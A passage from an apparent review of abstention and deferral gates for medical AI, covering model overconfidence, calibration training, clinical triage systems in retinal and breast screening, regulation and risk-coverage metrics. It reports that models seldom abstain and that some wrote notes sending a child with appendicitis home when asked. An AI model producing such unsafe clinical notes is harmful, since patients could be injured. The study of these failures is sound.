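*Answer, Clarify, or Abstain* (2026) tested four medical vision-language models on chest X-rays, CT scans and retinal photographs, using damaged images, damaged text, and questions paired with the wrong image. Accuracy fell sharply, and entropy-based scores were only weakly related to whether an answer was right. A small network that used the model's internal values had an AUROC up to 6–8 percentage points higher than the entropy scores, including semantic entropy. It needed only one run of the model and fewer than 500 labelled examples.

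### Confidence stated in words

The simplest method is to ask the model to rate its confidence, for example from 0 to 100. This is possible even when a company hides the token probabilities, and it adds only a few words to the answer. However, the rating may not match the model's accuracy.

Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis (2026), in *Confident but Unreliable*, asked six fairly small vision-language models about 4,032 brain MRI images from 250 people. The multiple-choice questions covered the type of scan, the direction of the slice, whether the image showed a brain, whether a tumour was visible and which side it was on. The last column of this table follows from the error rates that they report:

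| Model | Accuracy | Average confidence when wrong | Share of wrong answers with confidence of 80% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-12B | 67.0% | 96.8% | Nearly 100% |
| MedGemma-4B | 57.1% | 94.9% | Nearly 100% |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 56.7% | 91.7% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 56.3% | 81.9% | 82% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 53.1% | 92.2% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 51.4% | 84.4% | 73% |

Gemma-4-12B was the most accurate model and also the most confident when it was wrong. Withholding its answers when its confidence was below 80% would have caught almost none of its errors. A higher threshold might not have helped much either, because the model's calibration error implies that its average confidence on correct answers was at most about 98%.

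MedGemma-4B, a version of Gemma-3-4B with extra medical training, was better than Gemma-3-4B at detecting tumours but slightly more confident when wrong.

Sabbaghziarani and colleagues also showed the models 70 images of random noise or things other than brains. The models correctly abstained on 37% to 75% of them, and Gemma-4-12B did best. A model can therefore reject irrelevant images well and still fail to flag its errors on relevant ones.

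### Training a model to state its confidence

Senoglu, Toschi and colleagues (2026), in *Just how sure are you?*, trained two vision-language models to state their confidence more accurately:

1. They prepared four versions of each multiple-choice question, with either the real image or a black one, and with either the original wrong options or new ones.
2. They ran the model ten times on each version and recorded the share of correct answers, a.
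3. They adjusted the model to bring its stated confidence closer to a, and to make the difference in confidence between two versions match the difference in accuracy.

If the model gets a question right eight times out of ten with the image and three times without it, its confidence should be about 80% and 30%. The main penalty during training is the sum, over every confidence level v that the model could state, of:

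p(v) × (v − a)²

Here p(v) is the probability that the model states v. Another penalty keeps the training from changing the model's answers too much.

The researchers trained on questions from OmniMedVQA and tested on new questions from the same collection and on two unfamiliar collections. These are the results for MedGemma-4B:

| Test questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
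|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniMedVQA (familiar) | 0.628 | 0.926 | 0.146 | 0.184 |
| PMC-VQA (unfamiliar) | 0.533 | 0.640 | 0.445 | 0.097 |
| MedXpertQA (unfamiliar and difficult) | 0.486 | 0.514 | 0.656 | 0.184 |

Most of the improvement in ranking errors disappeared on unfamiliar questions. On MedXpertQA, where the model got 23% of the answers right, its confidence became much closer to its accuracy but still couldn't separate right answers from wrong ones. A hospital could take the lower confidence as a reason not to use the model for such questions at all, but couldn't use it to choose which answers to show. The other model, Qwen2-VL-7B, showed a similar pattern, with AUROCs of 0.884, 0.703 and 0.487 after training.

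Running the model several times didn't solve this either. Senoglu and colleagues tested two existing methods that combine the stated confidence from five runs, and both performed close to chance on MedXpertQA.

### Probabilities over listed answers

If the possible answers are known in advance, a gate can avoid some of the problems of free text by giving each answer a probability. One way is to compute the token probability of every listed answer and rescale these probabilities to add up to 1.

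Rescaling the probabilities of a list of answers to sum to 100% can favour answers that have only one common name. Suppose a model assigns 60% to a heart attack, split evenly between "heart attack" and "myocardial infarction", and 40% to "angina". If the list contains only "heart attack" and "angina", their rescaled probabilities are 43% and 57%, so the less likely diagnosis gets the higher probability.

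Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, trained a model to score the listed answers directly. The model reads the image, question and candidate answers together, then applies a softmax to the candidates' scores. They compared it with a text-generating model that started from the same network and was trained on the same images.

The new model was about as accurate as the text-generating model in most tasks. In classification, its average accuracy across classes was 69%, compared with 65% for the text-generating model, but it was slightly worse at counting cells. Its reliability error, a measure of miscalibration, was between 9 and 126 times lower in three of the four types of task. Tang and Chen caution that their model also had an extra trained component and learned from more labels per image, so listing the answers may not explain all of the improvement.

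A list also brings back the closed-set assumption, so the model needs an option to abstain and has to be willing to choose it.

### When the right answer is missing

Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, tested whether five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, would abstain when no answer was correct. They removed the correct option from half of 990 medical exam questions and told the models that they could abstain if no option was appropriate. The models still chose a wrong option on 53% to 82% of the altered questions.

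Instructions that encouraged the models to abstain when uncertain lowered the average from about 70% to 48%. Four of the models lost only about 1 percentage point of accuracy on the unaltered questions. Grok 3 improved the most, from 75% to 29% on one set of questions, but lost more accuracy.

Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs (Almost) Never Abstain Under Medical Uncertainty*, also replaced the correct option with "I abstain". Models rarely chose it, even when the researchers hid the question and showed only the options.

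Exam questions may exaggerate the problem, because the options normally include a right answer. Handler and colleagues therefore also tested the models on 861 realistic health conversations and on 191 requests that doctors wrote to provoke unsafe answers. Other language models judged the responses. On average, the models responded inappropriately in 30% of the conversations and to 78% of the doctors' requests.

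The models were much better at holding back when a conversation mentioned an obvious danger. When important information was missing, they answered too soon in 5–36% of conversations where the case sounded urgent and in 73–96% where it sounded harmless.

Of the five models, Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on the altered exam questions and best on the provocative requests, so a hospital can't rely on a single abstention test to choose a model.

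### When information is missing from the question

Machcha and colleagues kept the correct option in medical exam questions but used another language model to delete key details that the tested model needed to find it. They tested every question with and without an option to abstain.

Adding the option to abstain increased uncertainty far more than removing the details did. Uncertainty was measured by the number of options in a conformal prediction set, so part of the increase may come from having one more option to include. Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference to how often the models abstained.

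Annotators then reviewed some of the questions with missing details. They judged that the model should have abstained in 38 of 49 cases. It abstained in only 7, and the annotators agreed with 5 of those abstentions. The model therefore rarely abstained without good reason, but it missed 33 of the 38 cases in which it should have abstained. The sample is small, but the result fits the much larger tests by Handler and colleagues.

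### Whether a written rationale is evidence

A rationale can sound convincing even when it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. Most of the evidence on the value of rationales is indirect.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues tested whether answers depended on the image. When they replaced the image with a blank one, the models lost 61% of their correct answers, so the image mattered overall. On one set of multiple-choice questions, they then swapped in three unrelated photographs and looked for answers that never changed. These answers were slightly less accurate than the rest, but only one of the nine confidence scores was significantly lower for them. That score was the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its own answer was correct.

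A gate could run this test, since a model that gives the same answer about an X-ray and a holiday photograph probably didn't use the X-ray. A rationale that describes the X-ray would then be misleading. But accuracy differed by only about 1.7 percentage points, so the test would be a weak way to find errors.

A model can also give a sensible rationale with an unsafe answer. Handler and colleagues described a child with clear signs of appendicitis and asked the models to write notes sending the child home with antibiotics. Grok 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the notes, and sometimes named appendicitis as the most likely diagnosis in the same response. A doctor who read the whole response could notice the contradiction, but a gate that checked only whether the diagnosis was plausible would miss it.

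Longer reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model more cautious. Machcha and colleagues found that Qwen models abstained slightly less often with thinking mode turned on.

*Mind the Gap* (Testoni and Calixto, 2026) studied uncertainty measures for clinical questions, including some based on the model's reasoning. The reliability of these measures depended on the medical specialty and the type of question, so a threshold that works in cardiology may not work in another specialty.

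A model's rationale is weak evidence that its answer is right. It is more useful for detecting wrong answers, when it contradicts the answer or describes something that isn't in the image.

### What local labels can certify

A hospital can test a confidence score on its own questions if it knows the correct answers. Khanmohammadi and colleagues studied certified coverage, the share of answers that a gate can show with a statistical guarantee based on such labelled questions. In their main tests, the guarantee was that no more than 20% of the answers shown would be wrong, with a 5% chance that the guarantee would fail.

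Thresholds chosen without local labels were unreliable. When every answer with a confidence of at least 0.8 was shown, the error rate exceeded 20% in 12 of the 28 combinations of model, score and dataset in which any answer reached that confidence. Choosing a threshold because it kept the error rate below 20% on the labelled questions was also unreliable. Across all tests with different numbers of labels, the error rate on new questions exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 cases with such thresholds, compared with 1 of 210 with certified thresholds.

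A hospital can use all its labels to certify a threshold for an existing score. Or it can use half to retrain the score and half to certify the threshold. These are the results for one probe with 1,000 labelled questions from SLAKE, a collection about CT, MRI and X-ray images:

| Model | Accuracy | Certified coverage, threshold only | Certified coverage, retrained score |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 72.3% | 30.5% | 70.0% |
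| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.4% | 54.1% | 64.9% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 64.6% | 38.2% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 51.8% | 4.4% | 12.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 47.5% | 0% | 0% |

With 1,000 labels, retraining the score worked better than keeping the original for most models, but it can do worse with fewer labels. With 500 labels, Qwen3-VL-8B's certified coverage was 48.7% with the original score and 5.1% with the retrained one, because only 250 labels were left to certify the threshold. On harder questions about pathology images, no model had any certified coverage with its original score, but retraining with 2,500 labels raised Qwen3-VL-8B's coverage to 28.9%.

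An error rate of 20% would be too high for many medical uses. At a 10% limit, the best result for any single model was 26.9%, and at a 5% limit no method could certify any answers.

The retrained probe partly learned which kinds of question the models tend to get right. On SLAKE, a simple classifier given only the question ranked errors with an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.695 for the original probe and 0.835 for the retrained one. But with a single guarantee covering all five models, the question-only classifier certified 13.3% of answers, while the retrained probe certified 37.6%.

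The certificates for SLAKE cover new questions about the same images, because the dataset has about 12 questions per image. When the researchers counted each image as one independent case, coverage fell from 37.6% to 30.6% for the retrained probe and from 6.8% to zero for the original probe. Another language model, not a doctor, judged which answers were correct.

### Asking for missing information

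*Answer, Clarify, or Abstain* proposes that a model ask for clarification when an input is damaged and abstain when the case itself is uncertain. If an image is blurred, for example, the hospital can take another one, which may be quicker than sending the case to a specialist.

Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, tested whether language models can choose between giving a diagnosis, asking for one more piece of information and deferring to a doctor. They made 200 cases from 50 synthetic patients by revealing 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of each patient's information. A model that asked could choose one of the remaining items, and then had to give a diagnosis or defer.

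The three models tested, Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT-5.6 Terra, disagreed on which action to take in 137 of the 200 cases. When the models had all the available information, Gemini gave a diagnosis in 92% of cases, while Qwen still asked for more information in half of them.

Yang and Wu also ran Qwen on the same cases with only two choices, to decide or abstain. Their results work out as follows:

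| | Decide or abstain | Decide, ask or defer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnoses | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |
| Selective risk | 23% | 28% |

The option to request information reduced Qwen's correct diagnoses by 27 and its wrong ones by only 2, so a larger share of the diagnoses it gave were wrong. Some of the lost correct diagnoses were probably cases in which Qwen requested information that didn't exist.

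Qwen's choice of question didn't clearly help either. It gave a diagnosis in 68% of cases after receiving the item it had selected, compared with 57% after a randomly chosen item, but about two thirds of its diagnoses were correct either way. Receiving the selected item may have made Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis without making its diagnoses more accurate.

These results show that adding an "ask" option doesn't by itself make a model safer, but they don't mean that asking is a bad idea. The patients were synthetic, Qwen could ask only once, and it was the only model that Yang and Wu tested with both sets of choices. They also had no expert judgement of which action was best in each case.

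### How often leading models guess

The medical tests used models that companies have since replaced. For newer models, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* measures how often they guess on factual questions about health, law, business, software and other subjects. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, defines the hallucination rate as follows:

hallucination rate = wrong answers ÷ (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

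The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a correct one. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon at medium effort and Argon at high effort, have the lowest rate, at 4%.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79% at maximum effort, but guesses much more often. Its net score (the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones) is 67, so it answers about 12% of the questions wrongly. When it doesn't get a question right, it gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining about 57% of the time.

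A low hallucination rate doesn't require much knowledge. A model that answered no questions would have a rate of zero, and the small model LFM3-1.7B has a rate of only 8%. For a gate, selective risk, the share of attempted questions that a model gets wrong, is more informative. If Fable gave no partial answers, it would attempt about 91% of the questions and get 13% of those wrong.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that, when the test launched, all but three models were more likely to give a wrong answer than a correct one. Current results aren't directly comparable because Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced some of the questions in October.

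The net score gives a model 1 point for a correct answer, subtracts 1 for a wrong one and gives 0 for declining. A guess therefore raises the expected score whenever it has more than a 50% chance of being right. In terms of Chow's rule, this sets d, the penalty for withholding an answer, at 0.5. A hospital that considers a wrong answer ten times as bad as a withheld one would set d at 0.1 and want the model to answer only when it has at least a 90% chance of being right. A model that answers whenever doing so raises its expected net score would answer too often for that hospital.

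## Where withheld cases go in clinical practice

When a gate withholds an output, the patient still needs a result. Hospitals differ in who takes over the case and in what that person sees:

| Arrangement | When the gate withholds the output | Who takes over | What they see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image-quality gate | The image is too poor to grade | A specialist, often at another appointment | No AI result |
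| Decision referral | The AI's score is neither clearly normal nor clearly suspicious | The radiologist | The scan without an AI assessment |
| Withholding one finding | The model is unsure about that finding | The radiologist | The model's other findings |
| Learning to defer | A clinician is likely to do better than the model | The clinician | The case without the AI's answer |

### Photographs that are too poor to grade

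Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Screening programmes look for it in photographs of the back of the eye. In 2018, IDx-DR became the first system for this task to get US approval to give results without a doctor reading the images. It works in four steps:

1. A nurse or assistant takes four photographs, two of each eye.
2. The software checks their quality.
3. If the quality is good enough, the software gives one result for the patient: no, mild, moderate or severe retinopathy.
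4. If not, it reports insufficient quality and gives no result, so the patient needs an eye doctor.

Many patients end up at step 4. In *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR*, Hunfeld, Tayar and colleagues (2026) tested the system on 875 patients at a German diabetes hospital. Staff couldn't get photographs of 92 patients (10.5%), and the software rejected the photographs of another 228 (26.1%), so 63% of patients got a result. Staff didn't retake rejected photographs or use eye drops to widen the pupils, so a clinic that did either might get results for more patients.

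The rejected patients had an average age of 61, compared with 46 for those who got a result, and they had smaller pupils. The software rejected about 60% of patients with a cataract that obscured the doctor's view of the retina. An image-quality gate can therefore send some groups of patients to a second appointment much more often than others.

Poschkamp, Kantz and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data*, studied 1,716 patients at the same hospital over a longer period that overlapped with the first study. IDx-DR rejected the photographs of 25.5% of them. Among patients with a result, it detected 90% of those with more than mild retinopathy. Among all patients, it detected 53%, counting a missing result as a missed case. Patients without a result should see a doctor anyway, so the lower figure doesn't mean that 47% of patients with more than mild retinopathy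 would go untreated.

Poschkamp and colleagues also tested RetCAD, which marks poor photographs but still gives them a score from 0 to 5. They worked out what would happen if an eye doctor examined everyone with a positive result or no result:

| System | Patients sent to an eye doctor | Severe cases missed |
|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | 900 | 2 |
| RetCAD, standard threshold | 369 | 13 |
| RetCAD, threshold lowered to 0.1 | 766 | 2 |

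Of the 900 patients that IDx-DR would send to a doctor, 571 had no result. With the lower threshold, RetCAD missed the same number of severe cases as IDx-DR and sent fewer patients to a doctor, even though it scored the poor photographs. But the researchers chose that threshold using the same patients, so RetCAD might do worse on others.

### When the specialist is in another town

A missing result matters more when the patient can't easily see a specialist. In *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who used Google's retinopathy system at 11 clinics in Thailand. They found that the image quality the system required conflicted with what the clinics could achieve with limited resources.

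The system rejected more than a fifth of the images, as MIT Technology Review reported in *Google’s medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses often took the photographs in poor light while screening dozens of patients an hour. Patients with rejected images had to visit a specialist at another clinic on another day, which was difficult for those without a car or time off work. Some nurses spent time retaking or editing rejected images, and they were frustrated when they believed an image showed no disease and the extra appointment was unnecessary.

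In a later Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, regional specialists checked every image as a safety measure. Of 7,651 patients, 31.5% were referred because of eye disease, poor vision or an ungradable image.

Rejecting a photograph helps a patient only if they attend a follow-up appointment, but few studies follow patients after a rejection. *Follow-up in a point-of-care diabetic retinopathy program in Pittsburgh* describes evidence on what doctors find at these appointments as scarce. *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, a systematic review, notes that the studies it covers lack data on ungradable images, so the dropout rate among these patients is unknown.

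### Quality checks that let poor images through

A quality gate can also accept images that it should reject. Krogh, Ørskov and colleagues (2026), in *The diagnostic accuracy of AI-assisted diabetic retinopathy screening in primary care*, tested the RetinaLyze software at ten Danish general practices. The software can flag an image as too poor to analyse, but it flagged none. At least one of two human checkers judged 68 images (18.6%) to be ungradable.

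The software missed retinopathy in five images, and the checkers had rejected two of them. Removing the poor images raised the share of retinopathy cases detected from 73.7% to 80%, but only 19 images showed retinopathy, so the size of the improvement is very uncertain. The removal also left 20 of the 183 patients with no images to analyse.

*Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a study in India, reports a similar problem. Human graders rejected images of 50 of 686 eyes, but the AI identified only 8% of these as ungradable. Of the 50 eyes, 21 had cataracts.

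### Decision referral in mammography

In decision referral, an AI system makes the decision on scans it is confident about and leaves the rest to a radiologist. Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated this with past scans from German screening sites. Their system gives each scan a score from 0 to 1 for how suspicious it looks, and uses two thresholds:

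1. If the score is below the lower threshold, the system classifies the scan as normal.
2. If the score is above the upper threshold, the system classifies it as suspicious.
3. If the score is in between, a radiologist reads the scan without seeing the AI's assessment.

In the main version, Leibig and colleagues set the lower threshold to give the AI a sensitivity of 97% and the upper one to give it a specificity of 98%. (Sensitivity is the share of cancers that a reader detects, and specificity is the share of healthy women whom the reader correctly clears.) These are some of the results from two sites that the AI had not seen in training:

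| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Scans correctly tagged normal by the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 87.2% | 93.4% | – |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% | – |
| Referral, thresholds at 95% and 99% | 86.8% | 95.9% | 73.8% |
| Referral, thresholds at 97% and 98% | 89.8% | 94.3% | 63.0% |
| Referral, thresholds at 99% and 95% | 93.3% | 91.0% | 44.5% |

The AI alone was worse than the average radiologist, but the main version of decision referral was better than either. This was possible because the AI was much more accurate on the scans with very high or low scores.

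The simulation assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI decision. It also included only cancers that screening had detected, so it couldn't measure how well the AI or the radiologists detected cancers that both original readers had missed. Vara, the system's developer, funded the study.

As with other confidence gates, an unfamiliar scan can also get a score near 0, and the system will then classify it as normal.

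### Decision referral in live screening

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of a version of this system in live care. It covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between 2021 and 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's scans, and each could choose whether to use the AI-supported software.

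Radiologists made the final decision on every scan. If the AI confidently classified a scan as normal, the radiologist saw a "normal" tag in the list of scans to read. If the AI rated a scan highly suspicious, an alert appeared only if the radiologist called the scan normal. The alert marked the suspicious area, and the radiologist could accept or reject it. The software showed neither a tag nor an alert for scans with scores between the thresholds, which made up about 39% of scans in the AI group.

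After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one of them used the AI and 5.7 when neither did. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with the AI and 38.3 without it. Alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in scans the AI had tagged as normal, which a fully automatic version would have missed.

PRAIM wasn't a randomised trial, and the AI's normal tags affected which scans ended up in each group. Some radiologists read the scans tagged as normal in the AI software, then switched to other software for the rest. This made cancer more common in the group without AI. Eisemann and colleagues corrected for this by giving more weight to scans that were comparable between the groups, taking into account which radiologists read them and whether the AI had tagged them as normal.

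The missing tag also gave the radiologist information, because it meant the AI hadn't classified the scan as clearly normal. In the AI group, radiologists found cancer in about 1.6% of untagged scans and 0.013% of tagged ones, so an untagged scan was about 120 times as likely to lead to a cancer diagnosis.

PRAIM shows that a system that withholds uncertain predictions can work in live screening, but can't show how much the withholding helped. No group of radiologists saw the AI's uncertain predictions, so the study could only compare the whole system with screening without AI. The German IDx-DR studies also withheld results for real patients, but neither compared the system with a version that had no quality gate.

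### Withholding part of a case

A gate can withhold one finding and still show the others. This matters for models that check for many diseases at once. Suppose a chest X-ray model looks for 20 findings and is too uncertain about each one in 5% of X-rays. If these uncertainties are independent, at least one finding is uncertain in 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% of X-rays. A gate that withholds the whole case whenever any finding is uncertain would therefore withhold most cases, while a gate for each finding would withhold only 5% of the outputs. (In practice, a blurred image would make many findings uncertain at once, so the share of whole cases withheld would be lower.)

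When the software withholds a finding, a radiologist still has to check the X-ray for that disease, but the remaining outputs can serve as a second opinion. The display has to distinguish "not assessed" from "not found", because the radiologist may mistake a missing finding for a negative result.

The same choice arises in retinal screening when only one eye has usable photographs. In the German study, RetCAD marked photographs of 134 eyes from 120 patients as too poor to assess, but only 14 of these patients had poor photographs of both eyes. A system that gave separate results for each eye could still have given the other 106 patients a result for one eye. A positive result might make the appointment more urgent. A negative result would be less useful because a doctor would still need to examine the other eye.

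### Learning to defer

The gates described so far depend only on whether the model or the image is good enough, not on whether the clinician is likely to do better. In learning to defer, developers train the gate on the clinician's errors as well as the model's, so a difficult case can stay with the model if clinicians find it even harder.

One way to do this is to add "defer" to the model's list of labels. The training cases need a known diagnosis and a clinician's own answer. For each case, training tries to reduce this quantity:

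loss = −log p(right diagnosis) − c · log p(defer)

Here c is 1 if the clinician was right and 0 if wrong. The first term rewards the model for giving a high probability to the right diagnosis. The second rewards it for giving a high probability to "defer", but only on cases that the clinician got right. The model's probabilities must add up to 1, so it has to divide them between the two.

Suppose that, for a certain kind of X-ray, the most likely diagnosis is right with probability q and the clinician is right with probability r. The average loss is lowest when the model assigns probability q ÷ (1 + r) to that diagnosis and r ÷ (1 + r) to "defer", so it defers when r is greater than q. If pneumonia is 70% likely, the model defers to a clinician who is right 90% of the time on such X-rays, but not to one who is right 60% of the time.

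### CoDoC

Hospitals often can't retrain a commercial model. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, describe a system called CoDoC that adds a gate to a finished model. The gate needs only the model's score, the clinician's past opinion and the confirmed diagnosis for a set of cases. It tries to maximise:

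λ × sensitivity + (1 − λ) × specificity

The user chooses λ, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much finding disease counts relative to avoiding false alarms. For each possible score, CoDoC estimates whether deferring would raise or lower the λ-weighted total of these two goals.

In an invented example, the training cases include 100 women with cancer and 1,000 without, the AI reports cancer if its score is at least 0.5, and λ is 0.5:

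| AI score | AI's answer | What clinicians did | Change in sensitivity if deferred | Change in specificity if deferred | Change in total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–0.1 | No cancer | Found 1 cancer, recalled 30 healthy women | +1 point | −3 points | −1 point | Use AI |
| 0.4–0.5 | No cancer | Found 7 cancers, recalled 10 healthy women | +7 points | −1 point | +3 points | Defer |
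| 0.5–0.6 | Cancer | Missed 6 cancers, cleared 20 healthy women | −6 points | +2 points | −2 points | Use AI |

A confidence gate would treat the last two groups alike, because both have scores close to the threshold. CoDoC defers only the group with scores of 0.4–0.5, where the clinicians' opinions would improve the result.

When there are few cases, a handful of unusual ones can distort these estimates, so CoDoC smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores. Dvijotham and colleagues found that smoothing made almost no difference when they had plenty of data, but outperformed a direct search for the best thresholds when they had few cancer cases.

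A test of CoDoC used past mammograms from 25,856 British women. In Britain, two radiologists usually read each scan, with a third opinion if needed. When CoDoC could defer cases to this procedure, it detected cancer at the same rate as the procedure alone and lowered recalls from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women. The average number of human reads per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7.

A model that is less accurate than radiologists can still be useful. In one US dataset, the AI alone had a sensitivity of 86.7% and a specificity of 70.0%, compared with 96.7% and 84.5% for the radiologists. CoDoC kept the radiologists' sensitivity and raised specificity to 90.9%, while reducing human reads by 53%. The test set contained only about 30 cancers, so the sensitivity figures are imprecise.

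Deferral doesn't always improve results, though. Dvijotham and colleagues also tested five commercial systems that decide from a chest X-ray whether someone needs a tuberculosis test. At about the same sensitivity, CoDoC raised the specificity of three of them by 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points, but it didn't improve the two most accurate systems. To find out whether a better gate could have helped, the researchers trained a more flexible version on the test cases themselves. Even this version barely improved on the AI alone, so no gate based on those systems' confidence scores could have helped much.

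All these results come from simulations on past cases. The gate also needs local data. When the researchers applied the British model to a new US population, they trained the gate on cases from that population, and the combination did better than either the AI or the radiologists alone.

### Deferral with measures of uncertainty

Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, gave the gate more information about the model's uncertainty. They trained 50 networks to make the same diagnosis. A smaller network then received all 50 probabilities and two measures of entropy, and output either a diagnosis or "defer".

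They compared this with a single network that had an extra "defer" label but no measures of uncertainty. The F1 score in the table combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct, and it covers only the patients whom the system didn't defer:

| Diagnosis | F1 score | Deferred without uncertainty | Deferred with uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) | 0.96 | 69% | 36% |
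| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.84 | 75% | 51% |
| Heart attack | 0.88 | 55% | 38% |
| Any other chronic illness | 0.82 | 54% | 49% |

For pleural effusion, the new method nearly halved the number of patients who needed a doctor's diagnosis. Some of the benefit may come from using 50 networks instead of one, because ensembles often rank errors better. On the heart attack task, a simple entropy threshold on the same ensemble did almost as well, deferring 51% of patients at an F1 score of about 0.90, compared with 49% for the new method. The threshold was useless on the X-rays because the 50 networks always agreed, so the entropy of their votes was zero.

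Liu and colleagues had no clinicians' diagnoses to learn from, so they replaced c in the loss with a constant, α. In theory, the model then defers whenever its top diagnosis has a probability below α, which is Chow's rule with d equal to 1 − α. The method therefore can't learn which cases clinicians get wrong. (In the experiments, a lower α led to more deferral, the opposite of what the printed formula implies, so the code may apply the weight differently.)

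The researchers also balanced the numbers of patients with and without each condition. Most patients in an ordinary hospital don't have a collapsed lung, so both the F1 scores and the deferral rates could be quite different there.

### Routing by risk of disease

A Swedish trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to mammography screening with or without AI. In the AI group, one radiologist read the scans that the AI scored as lower risk and two read those it scored as higher risk, so a person still saw every scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports the full results. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

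The trial shows that hospitals can use a score to allocate radiologists' time on a large scale. It didn't test whether a gate can identify cases the model is likely to get wrong. Two radiologists will read a scan with an obvious tumour that the AI correctly scores very high, but only one will read an unfamiliar kind of scan that the AI wrongly scores very low. A gate based on the AI's competence would give the unfamiliar scan more attention than the obvious tumour.

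### Rules and monitoring

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, doesn't require medical AI to withhold uncertain outputs. For high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, it requires companies to state known limitations in the instructions, design the system so a person can disregard or override its output, and monitor it after sale. These requirements don't apply to medical devices before August 2027. A system that shows every output could probably meet them if its instructions explain when the outputs are unreliable.

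The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a category for retinal diagnostic software when it authorised IDx-DR in 2018. The rules for this category require instructions on how to take good images and warnings about anything that affects image quality. No general US rule requires a medical device to withhold uncertain outputs.

Hospitals therefore have to decide for themselves whether a gate is good enough. In *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers’ Quality Assurance Approaches for AI*, Lundström and Lindvall (2022) argue that regulatory approval isn't enough and that each hospital should test a system on its own cases and keep monitoring it. They suggest recording every case in which a clinician changes or discards the AI's result.

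A hospital can also track how many cases the gate withholds, which requires no diagnoses. In the screening programme described in *Improving diabetic retinopathy screening using artificial intelligence*, the share of ungradable cases rose from 12.2% in 2019 to 20.9% in 2021, then fell to 7% in 2023. The share of all screened cases that led to an in-person eye examination rose from 2.58% to 9.29% between 2019 and 2021, although the share with possible retinopathy stayed fairly constant. A rate of zero can also be a warning. In the Danish practices, the quality check withheld no images, although people considered 68 of them ungradable.

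## Measuring whether the gate catches errors

A hospital can count the outputs its gate withholds, but to find out how many of them were wrong, it needs cases with known diagnoses and a measure of how well the gate's score separates wrong predictions from correct ones. Researchers have used several measures, and which gate is best can depend on the measure.

### The risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve plots selective risk, the error rate among shown outputs, against coverage. To draw one, a researcher sorts the predictions from most to least confident, shows them one at a time, and recalculates selective risk after each one.

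Suppose two models each make predictions for ten X-rays, and each model's predictions are ranked from most to least confident. Model X gets the first, ninth and tenth wrong, while Model Y gets the fourth, sixth, seventh and eighth wrong.

| Outputs shown | Model X: errors shown | Model X: selective risk | Model Y: errors shown | Model Y: selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
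| 2 | 1 | 50% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 1 | 25% | 1 | 25% |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| 6 | 1 | 17% | 2 | 33% |
| 7 | 1 | 14% | 3 | 43% |
| 8 | 1 | 13% | 4 | 50% |
| 9 | 2 | 22% | 4 | 44% |
| 10 | 3 | 30% | 4 | 40% |

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is the average of the selective risks, so a lower value is better. For model X it is:

(1.00 + 0.50 + 0.33 + 0.25 + 0.20 + 0.17 + 0.14 + 0.13 + 0.22 + 0.30) ÷ 10 = 0.324

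Model Y scores 0.256 on this measure, which makes it look better than model X, even though it makes more errors and its confidence is worse at identifying them. Its failure-detection AUROC is 0.63, compared with 0.67 for model X.

The cause is model X's one confident error. When the gate shows a single output, that error makes the selective risk 100%, and it keeps the risk high for the next few steps. An error in place r adds this much to the AURC:

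(1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/10) ÷ 10

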